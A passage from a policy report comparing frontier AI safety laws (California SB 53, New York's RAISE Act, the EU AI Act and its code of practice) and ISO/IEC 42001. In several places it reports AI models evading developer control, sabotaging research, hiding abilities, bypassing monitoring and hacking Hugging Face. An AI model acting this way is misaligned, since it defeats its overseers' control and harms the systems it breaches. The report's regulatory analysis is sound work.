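- managing catastrophic risk from the developer's own use of its models, including models that get around oversight

New York copied the list almost word for word. The two laws differ more in their deadlines and supervision.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) |
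| --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Review of the framework | At least once a year | Same |
| Material change to the framework | Publish it with a justification within 30 days | Same |
| Report on a new or substantially modified model | Before or at release | Same |
| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the state accepts |
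| Critical safety incident | Report within 15 days of discovery | Report within 72 hours of determining that it happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it did |
| Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours | Same |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
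| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

All frontier developers must include basic facts in the release report, such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and describe how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers can meet these requirements by publishing a model card that contains this information.

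This rule closes much of the gap that Google relied on when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. SB 53 exempts a release only if the main purpose of giving outsiders the model is to develop or evaluate it, so calling a model "experimental" is not enough by itself. A developer would find it hard to claim that purpose for a product it is advertising to the public.

The summaries on internal use are confidential, and California exempts them from its public records law. Developers can redact the documents they publish, for instance to protect trade secrets. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as they can, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

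SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not silence or punish a "covered employee" who reports a breach of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

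*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports criticism of late amendments that narrowed the group of employees SB 53's whistleblower provisions cover. "Illusion" is a bit strong, because other employees who report a breach keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law. But they do not get SB 53's protection for reporting a danger that breaks no rule. That matters under a law that holds developers to their own frameworks, because a developer can follow a weak framework and still do something dangerous.

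Only the attorney general can sue for the fines. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face one. SB 53 doesn't specify whether a breach that lasts a month counts as one violation or thirty.

### What the figure of fifty people means

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of three ways:

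1. It gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

The RAISE Act uses the same definition. The numbers in it only determine which dangers the framework has to address. They are not a risk threshold for release, because neither state forbids a developer to release a model that poses a catastrophic risk.

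If a developer estimates a 2% chance per year that its model will cause an incident of this size, SB 53 does not prevent it from releasing the model, provided its framework covers the ten matters and it follows the framework. A risk of killing 40 people is outside the definition however likely it is, unless the property damage would exceed $1 billion. The act does not specify the probability at which a risk becomes "material".

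Developers may set a different threshold for severe harm in their own documents. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A framework that addressed only harms of that size would leave out an accident that killed 200 people, which California's definition includes.

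The high figures also limit which incidents developers must report. Under SB 53, an incident that hurts nobody counts only if it causes more than $1 billion in damage, or if a model deceives its developer to subvert controls in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the act did not cover the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, and that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the act, considered this a mistake. After the breach, OpenAI, which had opposed the act, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

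### New York's supervisor and the missing audits

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026. The rewrite brought it close to California's law. However, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that New York's new office can make rules to implement the act, while California's Office of Emergency Services has no such broad power.

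Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, large developers will also share the cost of running the office. They must file a statement of their ownership and contact details, and risk a fine of $1,000 a day if they don't. The amended act has no whistleblower section.

Neither state requires an outside audit. A developer must describe its approach to using third parties, but the laws set no minimum for outside testing, so a developer could apparently report that no outsiders helped assess a particular model.

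Legislators in both states had considered requiring audits. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that earlier Californian proposals included third-party audits. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiations in which the industry had a lot of influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, does require annual independent audits of whether leading developers comply with their own frameworks.

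CCIA, a technology trade association, argued against adding audits to the RAISE Act because they would bring "inflexible compliance costs without increasing safety". The cost would be small for these companies if the estimates of $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit are roughly right. The claim that audits would not increase safety is harder to accept, because without them the state has no routine way to discover a breach. Enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions, as Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025).

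### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A watchdog group, the Midas Project, made the first well-known allegation under SB 53 five weeks after the act took effect. It accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026 without safeguards that the company's own framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The model was the first that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under that framework, meaning that it might automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit useful software flaws by itself.

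The disputed wording is in a table in the *Preparedness Framework*. Under one column, for a model at the High level in cybersecurity, staff must "require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" before "large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards protect the developer from a model that works against it, for example by sabotaging research or hiding its abilities.

The column beside it explains two dangers of such a model. Attackers could use it to launch many more cyberattacks. "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", the model could also bypass the barriers and monitoring that constrain it. OpenAI defines that capability as being able to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

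The Midas Project reads the safeguards column on its own, so that any model at the High level needs the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI says the condition in the neighbouring column also applies to the safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) calls the framework's wording "ambiguous" and explains that the company meant to require the safeguards only for a model with both capabilities. OpenAI promised to clarify this in future versions of the framework. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

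The Midas Project's reading fits the words better, because the line about safeguards doesn't mention autonomy. But OpenAI's reading has some support, because the column's heading describes the safeguards as "risk-specific", and the risk they address is the one with the autonomy condition. A second table in the framework is ambiguous. Its row on long-range autonomy calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High in any category, which could mean every High model or only those that are also autonomous.

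Most of the case depends on this choice. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it monitored internal use of the model asynchronously, and that such monitoring could not prevent harm well enough to satisfy a safeguards report. If the Midas Project is right about the text, OpenAI has nearly conceded the breach.

If OpenAI is right, someone has to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. The company admitted that it had no robust test for this and had relied on proxies, such as a benchmark of computer-terminal tasks. It told Nolan that its internal experts had confirmed the result. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not rule out the capability, because an earlier, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

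According to the system card, testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model still made progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours of analysis. But experts were directing that work, so it doesn't show that the model could run an attack without them.

OpenAI also applied two standards of proof. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. For autonomy, it relied on the fact that it did not yet have evidence of the capability. If it had been equally cautious about autonomy, it might have had to add the safeguards even on its own reading.

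The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. By early December 2026 it had not publicly announced any action over GPT-5.3-Codex. The subpoena it served on OpenAI on 29 September was part of a separate investigation into the Hugging Face breach, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

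The lack of public action doesn't show that OpenAI complied. A prosecutor might hesitate to bring a case because a court would have to decide what the framework required before it could find a failure, and the state would have to persuade the court to reject OpenAI's interpretation of its own framework. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith covers only statements, so it would not protect OpenAI if it had failed to follow the framework.

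OpenAI could easily have avoided the dispute by adding the autonomy condition to its framework before the release. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the act requires so little.

### Do these laws reward vague promises?

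A law that punishes broken promises but does not require precise ones gives developers a good reason to be vague. The developer that promised two weeks of outside testing could replace "two weeks" with "an appropriate period" and behave exactly as before, with much less risk of a fine.

Legal enforcement may also make it riskier for developers to admit lapses. In 2024, Anthropic volunteered that it had finished some evaluations three days late, which caused it a little embarrassment. A similar admission about a framework published under SB 53 could become evidence in a lawsuit.

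The OpenAI case shows that ambiguous wording makes enforcement harder, but not that the law leads developers to write ambiguously. The disputed wording dates from April 2025, five months before Newsom signed SB 53, so OpenAI is unlikely to have chosen it to avoid the act's fines. The next version of OpenAI's framework will be better evidence of whether the law has this effect. Anthropic loosened some of its promises in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but it gave a reason other than avoiding fines.

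Defenders of these laws can reply that a framework must cover all ten matters, including how the developer defines its capability thresholds, so a general statement of good intentions is not enough. The attorney general can sue over a document that does not comply. The developer must also publish and justify any material change, so it can't weaken its framework quietly. Competitors, journalists and customers can compare the versions, much as reporters did with Google's principles, but without relying on archived copies.

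Publicity did have some effect in the OpenAI case. An outside group could compare the framework with the system card within days, and OpenAI had to explain its reading in public. But The Midas Project complains in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that developers are writing the standards by which others grade them, and publicity doesn't change that. Publicity works better against a developer that weakens a clear promise than against one whose promise was vague from the start.

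The content rules are similarly limited, because they list the subjects a framework must cover but barely specify how exact the developer must be on each. A framework that promised "appropriate" safeguards after an "expert assessment" of each model might cover several of the ten matters without containing one usable audit criterion. New York's wording is somewhat stricter, since a developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each matter. The new office could use its rule-making power to define what counts as detail. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists how detailed frameworks should be among the design choices California still has to make.

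The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That pace is a good reason for legislators not to write the tests themselves, but a weaker reason to let developers avoid specifics, because a developer can choose its own number and change it every month if it explains why.

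Two fairly small changes would give developers less reason to write vague frameworks. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and a legislature could apply the same rule to safety frameworks. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had a strong incentive to fix its table before the release. Annual audits like those in Illinois could also help, because an auditor could ask the developer to settle the meaning of ambiguous text before anyone had a particular model to defend.

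### Federal challenges

As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law displacing either state's act. In an executive order, President Trump has directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the California and New York laws may be prime targets. But the order only instructs agencies, and displacing a state law would take a federal statute or a successful court challenge.

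Congress could also keep the substance of these laws while taking enforcement away from the states. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a proposal from OpenAI to write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and preempt the states, so that developers would have one set of federal duties instead of three sets of state ones. The effect on the public would depend heavily on details such as whether Congress kept the Illinois audits and who could sue.

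SB 53 already defers to the federal government in some cases. California can let developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of its own if the federal one is at least roughly as strict. The act also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a developer's contract with a federal agency. Outsiders can't read the contracts for classified military work, so they may be unable to tell which of the act's duties still apply to it.

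## The EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models

California and New York mostly require developers to publish their plans. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, requires much more documentation but lets companies show most of it only to officials. One part of the Act covers high-risk AI systems, those used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Another covers general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, and adds duties for the most powerful ones. The Act calls the company that develops and sells a system or model its provider.

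The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, were due to start the same day, but the EU postponed them in July. As of December 2026, nobody has to keep the documentation that the Act will require for a hiring tool.

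### The file behind a CV-screening tool

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants by their CVs needs a risk management process, because the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. The company must identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate how serious they are, and reduce them until it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It must also test the software against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it chose beforehand, much as Bogen recommends for any evaluation. The Act doesn't set these thresholds, so one vendor could accept an error rate of 5% and another 15%, and each would have to defend its choice.

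The company also needs a quality management system, a set of written procedures for matters such as design, data handling, testing and incident reporting. The procedures must specify how often the company tests. The company chooses this interval, but an inspector can check it.

The main record is the technical documentation. According to the European Commission's *Article 11*, the company must draw it up before selling the tool, keep it up to date, and make it clear enough for the authorities to assess compliance. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists nine parts:

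| Part of the file | What it must contain | What an inspector could look for in the CV tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. General description | Purpose, version, hardware, user interface, instructions | Which version an employer was using in March |
| 2. Development | Design choices, origin and labelling of data, human oversight, cybersecurity, signed and dated test reports | Whether the tool learned from past hiring decisions, and whose |
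| 3. Functioning and control | Limits, accuracy for particular groups, foreseeable sources of discrimination | Accuracy for older applicants or people with career breaks |
| 4. Metrics | Why the performance measures suit this system | Why "agrees with recruiters" is a good measure of quality |
| 5. Risk management | A detailed description of the process | Which risks the company accepted, and its reasons |
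| 6. Changes | Relevant changes over the system's life | Whether an update altered the rankings |
| 7. Standards | The harmonised standards applied, or the company's alternative | How the company met any requirement without a standard |
| 8. Declaration | A copy of the EU declaration of conformity | Who signed it, and for which version |
| 9. Monitoring after sale | The system for evaluating performance in use, including a plan | How complaints from employers and applicants reach the company |

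Part 2 is the most useful for catching a company that tests repeatedly and keeps only its best result, because it requires "all test reports". It also requires the metrics used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts, so an inspector could learn that the company never compared results for men and women, which is a finding even if the tool turns out to be fair.

The vendor must keep this file for ten years after the tool goes on the market. The Act sets a much shorter minimum for logs, the records of events that a high-risk system must generate automatically while it runs. The vendor and the employer must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law requires longer. If an applicant rejected in January complains in September, the file will still show how the vendor tested the tool, but the log of that applicant's ranking may be gone.

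### When a provider may assess itself

The CV company will carry out its own conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on sale. Because the company checks itself, this is not assurance in the accountants' sense. The European Commission's *Article 43* prescribes self-assessment for almost all stand-alone high-risk uses, including employment, education and credit. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* requires the provider to verify its quality management system, examine its technical documentation and check that its development process matches that documentation.

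A notified body is an outside organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. Its role depends on the type of system:

- **Biometric systems**, such as face recognition, need a notified body unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or, where available, the Commission's common specifications. A provider that has applied them can choose to assess itself.
- **Products that already have EU safety rules**, such as medical devices, follow the assessment procedure in those rules. It may or may not involve a notified body.
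- **Other stand-alone uses**, such as the CV tool, don't involve one at all.

Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, then continues to monitor the quality system. The Commission can extend this procedure to hiring tools without a new act of parliament, but it must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work.

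The Act sets no fixed schedule for reassessment. A provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", but if the system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the outset don't count. A CV-screening tool that nobody modifies could go ten years without a new assessment, even though the jobs and the applicants would have changed. Monitoring after sale is supposed to catch this. The provider must follow its own plan for collecting and analysing data on how the system performs in use.

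### Later dates and missing standards

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses, which include employment, as the National Law Review notes. The date for AI in products with their own safety rules is now 2 August 2028.

The EU postponed the rules mainly because the harmonised standards were late. These are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows them is legally presumed to comply with the Act. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that companies were meant to have the standards and guidelines before the requirements took effect. In July 2026 the EU also cited delays in setting up national authorities, and told the Commission to have the supporting measures ready in time.

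Inspectors need the standards as much as companies do, because the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The delay affects biometric systems more directly, because providers can't assess their own systems if no standard or common specification exists.

The amendment also made the post-sale monitoring plan, which is part of the file, less uniform. Instead of imposing a template, as planned, the Commission will publish guidance with a voluntary one by 2 September 2027, three months before the hiring rules start.

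If the CV company sells its tool before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply only once the company significantly changes the design. This gives vendors a reason to launch early, though software that changes often may not stay exempt for long. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

### The most powerful general-purpose models

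The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. It defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most advanced models, could spread widely, and could seriously affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53, so a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations has the Act's systemic-risk duties in Europe but doesn't count as a frontier model in California.

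Exceeding the computing-power threshold only creates a presumption. A provider can argue that its model lacks such risks despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below it. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will.

Article 55 of the Act then gives the provider four duties:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing
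- assess and mitigate systemic risks
- track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

These duties are about as vague as the White House pledge of 2023. The detail is in a voluntary code of practice with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Nine independent experts drafted the safety and security chapter, which sets out ten commitments for models with systemic risk (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*). In a statement on a site run by the Future of Life Institute, the drafters describe the code as a tool for complying with the Act.

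Following the code is not conclusive evidence that a signatory complies with the Act. The 2026 amendment confirms that codes of practice, unlike harmonised standards, carry no presumption of conformity. Likewise, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, would have to show a breach of the Act itself to fine a signatory that had missed one of the code's deadlines.

### Who signed, and why Meta refused

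Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the code's signatories. Google said it would sign but warned that the regulation could stifle innovation, according to The Star's *EU transparency rules for general-purpose AI take effect* (2025). xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and objected strongly to the copyright rules.

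The European Commission's (2025) list of signatories also includes less familiar names, such as Accexible and AI Alignment Solutions. The number of signatories is a weak indicator of safety, because the safety chapter is relevant only to companies that have a model with systemic risk.

Meta refused to sign the code, according to GPAI Safeguards, an online guide to it. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the scope of the Act.

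Kaplan had a point about the code's scope, at least on external testing. The Act's preamble mentions "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate, whereas the code normally requires external evaluation. But a code that only repeated the Act would not have helped auditors. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought the code's safety chapter went far beyond current industry practice and could meaningfully improve safety if companies widely adopted it.

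Refusing to sign the code doesn't exempt Meta from the Act. If Meta provides a model with systemic risk, it has to show the Commission another adequate way to meet the same duties. The AI Office then has to assess a method it did not help design, without the code's deadlines to measure it against.

### When a signatory must evaluate its model again

The code uses both fixed dates and events to set when a company should act. Its main documents are a framework, which describes how the company manages systemic risk in general, and a Model Report, which explains why a particular model's risks are acceptable.

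| What happens | What the signatory must do | By when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It notifies the Commission of a new model | Approve its framework | Within four weeks, and at least two weeks before release |
| The model reaches a trigger point that the company has chosen | Run a lighter evaluation, such as an automated test | At that point |
| It releases a model | Complete a full risk assessment and a Model Report | Before release |
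| It makes a change that materially undermines its case for the model's safety | Repeat the full assessment and update the report | Before releasing the change |
| Something else undermines that case, such as a serious incident | Repeat the full assessment and update the report | Within a "reasonable amount of time" |
| Six months pass, for its most capable models on the market | Repeat the full assessment and send an updated report | At least every six months |
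| Twelve months pass after release, or it has grounds to doubt its framework sooner | Assess whether the framework is adequate and whether it followed it | Whichever comes first |

The company chooses the trigger points for lighter evaluations and must justify them in the framework. It could base them on time, training compute, stages of development or wider user access. An auditor can check whether the company ran an evaluation at each point it named, but there is no common standard for how far apart those points should be.

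The six-month rule has three exceptions. A company can skip the update if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an approved one. Even if the model hasn't changed, the discovery of a much better way to test for a dangerous ability can undermine the old assessment and require an update.

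A company normally sends the AI Office its Model Report by the day of release, redacting only what national security law requires. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the full one. A three-week delay, like the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card, could therefore be within the rules, but the company would already have had to give the AI Office its reasons for releasing the model.

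Under the code, a signatory's yearly review must cover any instance in which the company did not follow its framework, and explain why. Anthropic made such an admission voluntarily in 2024. The code does not require companies to publish the review. They must also keep track of their key decisions on risk so that they can show them to the AI Office on request.

### Four deadlines for reporting incidents

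The time allowed for a first report depends on the harm:

| Harm to which the model led, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the first report |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

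The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and the company must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. It must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and file a final report within 60 days after that. The deadlines allow for "exceptional circumstances".

The code has no equivalent of the billion-dollar minimum for damage in California's SB 53. The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models fell outside SB 53, but it would plausibly have counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the code, which would have required a report within five days.

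An inspector checking whether a company met a deadline would need to establish what the company knew and when. Samwald and colleagues note that relevant information is often scattered and "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of an incident. Signatories must therefore have a way of recording it beforehand. They must keep incident records for at least five years, and documentation of each model's design, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after its release.

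### Outside evaluators and the exceptions

A signatory must have outside evaluators test its model for each systemic risk as part of the full assessment. The evaluators must be financially and operationally independent of the company, and they need expertise in the risk, good information security and an agreement to protect trade secrets.

The company has to give its testers adequate time, computing power and access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. A company that allowed only three days would need a good explanation, even if it had never promised its testers more time.

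There are two exceptions. The first lets a company forgo outside evaluators if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. The new model must score at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and the company must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. The reference model must have gone through the full process or have been on the market before the code came out in July 2025. A company can therefore use an older model that no outsider ever assessed, provided nobody has reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A new model that beats its predecessors on the benchmarks doesn't qualify, so this exception should seldom apply to the most advanced releases.

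The other exception applies if the company looks for qualified evaluators early and fails to appoint any. The code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. The company may then go ahead without them, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This is sensible if qualified evaluators are scarce, but it could also reward a company that finds none because it offers unattractive terms. The AI Office should therefore ask to see the terms as well as the call.

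After release, the company must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to its most capable version and to one with minimal safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators for publishing their findings if they follow certain rules, and it can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. METR's October agreement, by contrast, let Anthropic veto publication, although the limit on delays might not have covered a review that involved no testing of a model.

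### Risk tiers that each company defines

A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable under criteria it writes itself. It must assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

For each of these risks, the company has to define "systemic risk tiers" based on what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The company describes the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimates when it will have a model in a higher one. It also has to explain why its use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable, and add a safety margin in case tests are weak or safeguards fail.

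Two developers might both measure cyber risk by how many of 50 simulated company networks a model can take over without help. The first starts its upper tier at 25 networks. Its model succeeds on 22, but the developer adds a margin of five in case the test missed some of the model's ability. The total of 27 means the model needs the stronger safeguards. The second developer starts its upper tier at 40 networks, so the same model with the same margin would be well below the threshold.

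Both sets of tiers are measurable, and both include a level that the model hasn't reached. To challenge the second developer, the AI Office would have to dispute its justification, for example by showing that a model able to take over 27 networks already gives criminals serious help. An auditor could check the score quite easily but would have to argue about where the threshold should be.

The tiers resemble the capability thresholds in companies' own safety policies. The code sets no common risk threshold. Companies must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they can use words instead of numbers, such as "moderate", or "unlikely" combined with "high" impact, so two careful assessors could give the same model different labels.

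The code does not directly explain why it sets no common numerical threshold. Its preamble suggests a reason, acknowledging that the most effective methods for making these models safe are still evolving and that scientific data may be too poor for a complete assessment. A single limit on expected deaths would be hard to enforce if companies' estimates differed by a factor of a hundred. A fixed test score would be easier to check, but it could become obsolete within months, and developers could train their models for the test.

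These reasons support reviewing a number often more than they support having none. The code does set a fairly concrete minimum for security. A company must plan to protect its model against attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. The figures are somewhat arbitrary, but they mean that every signatory must plan for the same kind of attacker. The AI Office could do something similar for cyber risk by publishing a reference test and asking each company to report its tiers on the test's scale.

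For now, companies can work from a public-domain template framework released by METR (2025), which covers acceptance criteria and timelines for reaching higher risk tiers. Frameworks that share a format are easier to compare, though companies still have to set the thresholds themselves.

### The AI Office since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, access models for evaluation, order corrective measures and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Models released before 2 August 2025 come under supervision in August 2027.

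Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, a request for documents must state its purpose, the information the Commission wants and the deadline. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, refusing a request is enough for a fine, and the Commission doesn't first have to prove that the model is dangerous.

The AI Office has started enforcement gently. In its answers to common questions, the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and says that one important thing did not change in August. The office had held such talks since 2025, and most of the relevant providers had signed the code. The office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models, as the Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

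Dialogue is a reasonable way to begin when rules are this new, and in conversation a company may admit a weakness that it would hide from a prosecutor. But outsiders can't tell whether the talks have changed anything, because they can't see whether the office accepted a company's risk tiers or asked it to tighten them.

The 2026 amendment gives the office stronger powers over certain AI systems, including most chatbots that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. Officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If a company under investigation offers a commitment, the office can make it legally binding. It can then reopen the case or impose a fine if the company breaks the commitment. The office must publish the main content of these decisions. Vague commitments would be much better if the office insisted on a number and a date before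 accepting them.

### Paperwork and later inspection

One complaint about the Act is that companies will produce documents instead of safer products. The CV company could complete all nine parts of its file, sign its own declaration and still sell a poor tool. Its staff might spend time on the file that they would otherwise have spent improving the tool. The EU conceded in the 2026 amendment that compliance was more burdensome than expected, and smaller companies will be able to use a simplified form.

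The documents are still worth demanding, mainly because nobody can create honest records of a test after the event. Suppose an equality body suspects in 2030 that the CV tool ranks women too low. It can obtain the file through the national authority that supervises the tool. The signed reports from 2028 would show whether the company had compared the tool's rankings of men and women, what it found and who approved the result. Without them, the company could say that it had tested for bias and found nothing worrying.

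Records can also expose a bad test of a general-purpose model. A Model Report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. An inspector who reads the samples might find that a model scored low on a hacking test because it refused to attempt the tasks. The model might score much higher if someone removed its safeguards.

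The complaint is strongest when it concerns the thresholds themselves. A complete file can prove that a company applied its own threshold correctly without showing that the threshold was a good one. The records also help only if someone competent reads them. The 2026 amendment calls on the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise, which will probably matter more than adding another part to the file.

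Journalists and researchers will see much less than the inspectors. Providers submit their documents through a confidential platform, according to the European Commission's guidelines. Signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. Fortune could show that Google's model card was late by comparing two dates, but a reporter who found no summary of a European Model Report would first have to show that the company was required to publish one.

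## Certificates for AI management systems and AI agents

EU officials will be able to read most of what AI providers document under the AI Act, but a hospital or bank choosing an AI supplier will not. Business customers increasingly ask suppliers for other proof, and many suppliers offer a certificate. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, while AIUC-1 covers particular AI agents, which are programs that use tools such as email, databases or payment systems to pursue a goal.

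### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to pursue its aims. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023) sets requirements for one that governs AI. Organisations of any size that develop, provide or use AI can apply it. It shares its structure with older ISO standards for quality and information security and, like them, leaves the hardest decisions to the organisation.

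| Element | What the company must do | What it decides for itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI policy | Have top management adopt a policy and assign responsibilities | Most of the aims |
| Risk assessment | Set criteria for acceptable risk, then identify and analyse the risks | How much risk is acceptable |
| Impact assessment | Assess the consequences for individuals, groups and society, including from foreseeable misuse | How to measure them, and what to do about a bad result |
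| Statement of applicability | List the controls it needs, and justify what it includes and leaves out | Which controls those are |
| Internal audit | Check its own system at planned intervals, using impartial auditors | The interval and the auditors |
| Management review | Have top management review the system at planned intervals | The interval and the improvements |

An annex lists 38 controls, such as recording where data came from, keeping event logs and giving staff a way to report concerns. A company can leave out a control if it explains why, and it can add its own.

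"At planned intervals" is better than "regularly" because an auditor can compare the plan with what happened. But a company can plan to repeat an impact assessment only every two years and still meet this requirement. The standard also lists significant changes as a reason for reassessment but does not define "significant". It sets no maximum error rate and no test that a model must pass.

In May 2026 Slovenia's standards body, SIST, published the European adoption of the text as *Information technology* (2026). Adoption as a European standard does not by itself make the text a harmonised standard, which would carry a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

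### How a company gets certified

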